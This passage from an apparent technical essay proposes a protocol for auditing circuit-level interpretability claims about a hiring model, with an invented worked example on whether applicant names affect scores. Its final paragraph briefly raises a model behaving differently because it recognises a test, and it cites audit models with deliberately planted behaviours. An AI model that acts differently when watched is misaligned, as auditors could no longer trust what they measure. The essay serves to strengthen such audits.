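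Verification suits a hiring model poorly even if the tools become fast enough. Names are separate points in embedding space, and almost none of the points between them are names. A region large enough to include all the names would also include many meaningless inputs on which the proof might fail. An auditor with a fixed list of names doesn't need a verifier, because running the model on every name shows how it treats each of them in a given application. At ten runs per second, trying 100,000 names in one application takes under three hours.

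| | Bootstrap bar | Certified Circuits | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Average overlap between circuits from resampled prompts | With 99.9% confidence, the majority vote on each certified part survives up to r edits to the prompts | The circuit stays close to the model throughout a continuous region |
| Models tested | GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters | Three image models and GPT-2 small | Small image models |
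| Cost | At least 100 circuit analyses | About 2.4 times one analysis | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit on average, against less than a second without proof |
| What can still go wrong | The method makes the same mistake every time | The method makes the same mistake every time | The circuit fails outside the region |

### What software can check

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues built several of these tests into CircuitKIT, which runs six checks with one command (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

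| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes corrupted values |
| Ablation | Faithfulness when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | Jaccard index and rank correlation between circuits from different samples |
| Robustness | How much the circuit's score changes on reworded or otherwise altered prompts |
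| Baselines | Whether the circuit beats others of the same size, chosen at random or by the size of their weights |
| Generalisation | How well the circuit works on a related task |

An optional seventh check repeats the discovery and measures how consistently an intervention based on the circuit has its intended effect.

For the comparison with random circuits, the library reports

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of random scores

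If the circuit scores 3.3 and random circuits average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z-score is 9. Even a z-score this high isn't decisive, because most small random circuits contain no complete route from input to output, so almost any connected circuit would beat them. A fairer comparison uses random circuits that connect input to output and draw on the same layers as the circuit being tested.

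The library's defaults could mislead an auditor testing for effects of names. Gradient methods need the clean and corrupted prompts to have the same number of tokens, so the software normally drops pairs that don't match. In a test of names, this removes pairs in which one name splits into more tokens than the other, which is more likely when one of the names is uncommon. The filing would then have no results for the applicants who may need the test most.

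The two faithfulness checks are little help in testing a claim that the model ignores names. If the claim is true, the checks divide by a number close to zero, and the software correctly marks the result invalid.

Seth and colleagues label each algorithm by how widely they have tested it. They have run six of the thirteen on several model families and validated the other seven, including exact patching, only on GPT-2 and IOI. An auditor would therefore have to test the library's implementation of exact patching before using it to settle a dispute. The file that the library saves with each analysis is more immediately useful, because it records the model, task, algorithm, settings and scores, which is much of what a second team needs to repeat the work.

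### A protocol

No published standard combines these proposals. The nine steps below combine them with the evidence about faithfulness, agreement and coverage, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Fix the claim and settings beforehand.** The analyst writes down the claim, its assumptions, the population of inputs, the tolerance, the cut-off and the result that would refute the claim, and gives this to the auditor before seeing any test data.
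2. **Screen with gradients.** The analyst uses gradient estimates to choose candidates when there are too many parts to patch, and treats a poor reliability score as a reason to patch a part.
3. **Measure exact effects.** The analyst patches every selected component, the ones just below the cut-off and any that another method selected.
4. **Patch in both directions.** The analyst does this for components singly and together, then disables the main ones to look for backups.
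5. **Test on held-out and adversarial inputs.** A random sample estimates how often the claim fails, and a deliberate search looks for the worst failures.
6. **Compare with random circuits of equal size.** These should connect input to output and use the same layers.
7. **Recover a planted circuit blind.** A third party plants a known mechanism in some copies of the model and leaves others alone. The analyst searches all of them without knowing which is which.
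8. **Have a second team repeat the work.** The team starts from the written claim, draws its own prompts and adds a different kind of method.
9. **Report every conflict.** The report gives the cause of each one, or says that nobody found it, and lists every analysis that anyone ran.

The blind test is the least developed step. Gupta and colleagues planted circuits at known locations, but only in small transformers. The AuditBench models are closer to a commercial model and were trained to have specific behaviours, but the training did not control which components produced them. An audit would need circuits at known locations in a model close to a commercial one, which may be difficult to achieve.

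### The protocol in the hiring audit

Suppose the hiring model has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks and can process ten applications per second. (All figures in this example are invented.) The company claims that twelve named heads together carry at least half of the effect of relevant work history on the score, and that the model does not use the applicant's name. The company and the auditor agree beforehand that the second claim fails if changing the name changes the score by more than 0.05 through any component.

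| Step | Work history | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient screening | EAP selects the twelve named heads | EAP selects nothing |
| Exact effects | Eleven heads have effects of 0.06 to 0.31, and the twelfth has 0.01 | Head P raises the score by 0.30, and head Q lowers it by 0.28 |
| Patching together, both directions | Noising the eleven heads removes 1.3 of a total effect of 2.0, and denoising restores 1.2 | Patching P and Q together changes the score by 0.02 either way |
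| Held-out inputs | The heads carry 1.2 of 1.9 | The score never moves by more than 0.05 in 1,200 random pairs |
| Adversarial inputs | The heads carry 0.4 of 1.9 on two-column résumés | The score moves by up to 0.22 for names that head Q ignores |
| Random sets of eleven heads | 0.1 on average, 0.5 at most | Not applicable |
| Blind test | No false alarms in ten unaltered copies | The company's procedure misses the planted heads in four of ten copies |
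| Second team | Selects 14 heads, nine of them among the eleven, and confirms the effect of the eleven | Finds P and Q |

The claim about work history passes after the auditor removes the twelfth head from it and limits it to single-column résumés. Because the auditor narrowed the claim after seeing the results, the auditor must test it on new data. On 300 new single-column résumés, the eleven remaining heads account for 1.2 of 1.9, or 63%.

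The two teams' circuits have a Jaccard index of 9/16 = 0.56, below the 0.8 threshold. This doesn't matter here, because the claim is about the effect of eleven particular heads and both teams measured that effect. The second team's five extra heads would matter only if the company had said that no other heads contribute.

The claim about names fails. EAP scored heads P and Q near zero because their attention is saturated, so the company missed them. The auditor found them by patching all 408 components on the 1,200 name pairs, which took about 14 hours in each direction.

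The blind test alone would have been enough to reject the claim, since a procedure that missed four of ten planted mechanisms cannot show that there are none. Even if the procedure had found all ten, the auditor could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 26% of such mechanisms. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 planted copies and no misses.

The company can still make a narrower claim. The 1,200 pairs consisted of 300 from each of four groups of names, so the sampling bound supports saying that changing the name moves the score by more than 0.05 for at most about 1% of applicants in any group. That evidence comes from comparing scores and needs no circuit. Looking inside the model also revealed that two effects of the name were cancelling out, so the auditor knew which names to try next, and some of them did change the score.

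### What each kind of claim needs

| Evidence | Presence | Role | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effects | The named components, singly and together | The named component, when only the information in its supposed role changes | Every component outside the circuit, or an upper limit on the effects missed, with tests of combinations |
| Direction of patching | Either, if the report says which | Both | Both, and again with the main components disabled |
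| Inputs | A random sample from the stated population | Cases where rival descriptions predict different results | A random sample from every group that matters, and a search for counterexamples |
| Comparison | Random sets of equal size | The best rival description | Planted mechanisms, to estimate how often the search misses one |
| Second team | Confirms the effect | Predicts new cases correctly from the description | Finds no counterexample with a different method |
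| Jaccard index above 0.8 | Helpful but not necessary | Helpful but not necessary | Not sufficient |

### Objections

Two teams can agree because they make the same mistake. If each overlooks 20% of the important heads and their errors are independent, both overlook a given important head 4% of the time. If both rely on gradients at the clean input, saturated attention causes them to miss the same heads, and the figure stays close to 20%. Under the protocol, the second team uses a different kind of method, which reduces this risk. The blind test also helps, but a third party can plant only mechanisms that someone knows how to build, and the model may contain others.

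Any threshold gives a company a target to tune its analysis toward. If each of twenty settings independently has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries them all has an 88% chance of at least one pass. A company can also shrink its circuit until only the most stable edges remain, as with the single-edge circuit that passed the 0.8 threshold. Fixing the settings in advance prevents this only if the auditor can see what the company ran before it fixed them. Reporting the measured value with its uncertainty also helps, because 0.79 and 0.81 are practically the same result.

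Choosing one official method would make reports easier to compare, but it could hide the disagreement that an auditor needs to see. If every company had to use EAP-IG with the same corruption and cut-off, two analysts would usually file similar circuits, and any error built into those settings would appear in both. Mahale's filability rule has the same weakness. A standard could set one reference configuration for comparison and require a contrasting one, such as exact patching in the opposite direction. Lin and Liu similarly require authors to state their assumptions but let them choose their own causal framework.

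The objection that the protocol takes too much time and work is harder to answer. Comparing scores for 1,200 name pairs takes 2,400 runs, or four minutes at ten runs per second. Patching every component on those pairs in both directions takes more than a day, and the planted copies and the second team could add weeks of skilled work. If the company only wants to say how often a change of name affects the score, the four-minute test measures that better. The full protocol is worth considering when a claim extends to inputs that nobody can sample, when behavioural tests give conflicting results, or when the model might behave differently because it recognises a test. In other cases, the auditor can ask the company to drop the circuit from the filing and rely on the comparison of scores.
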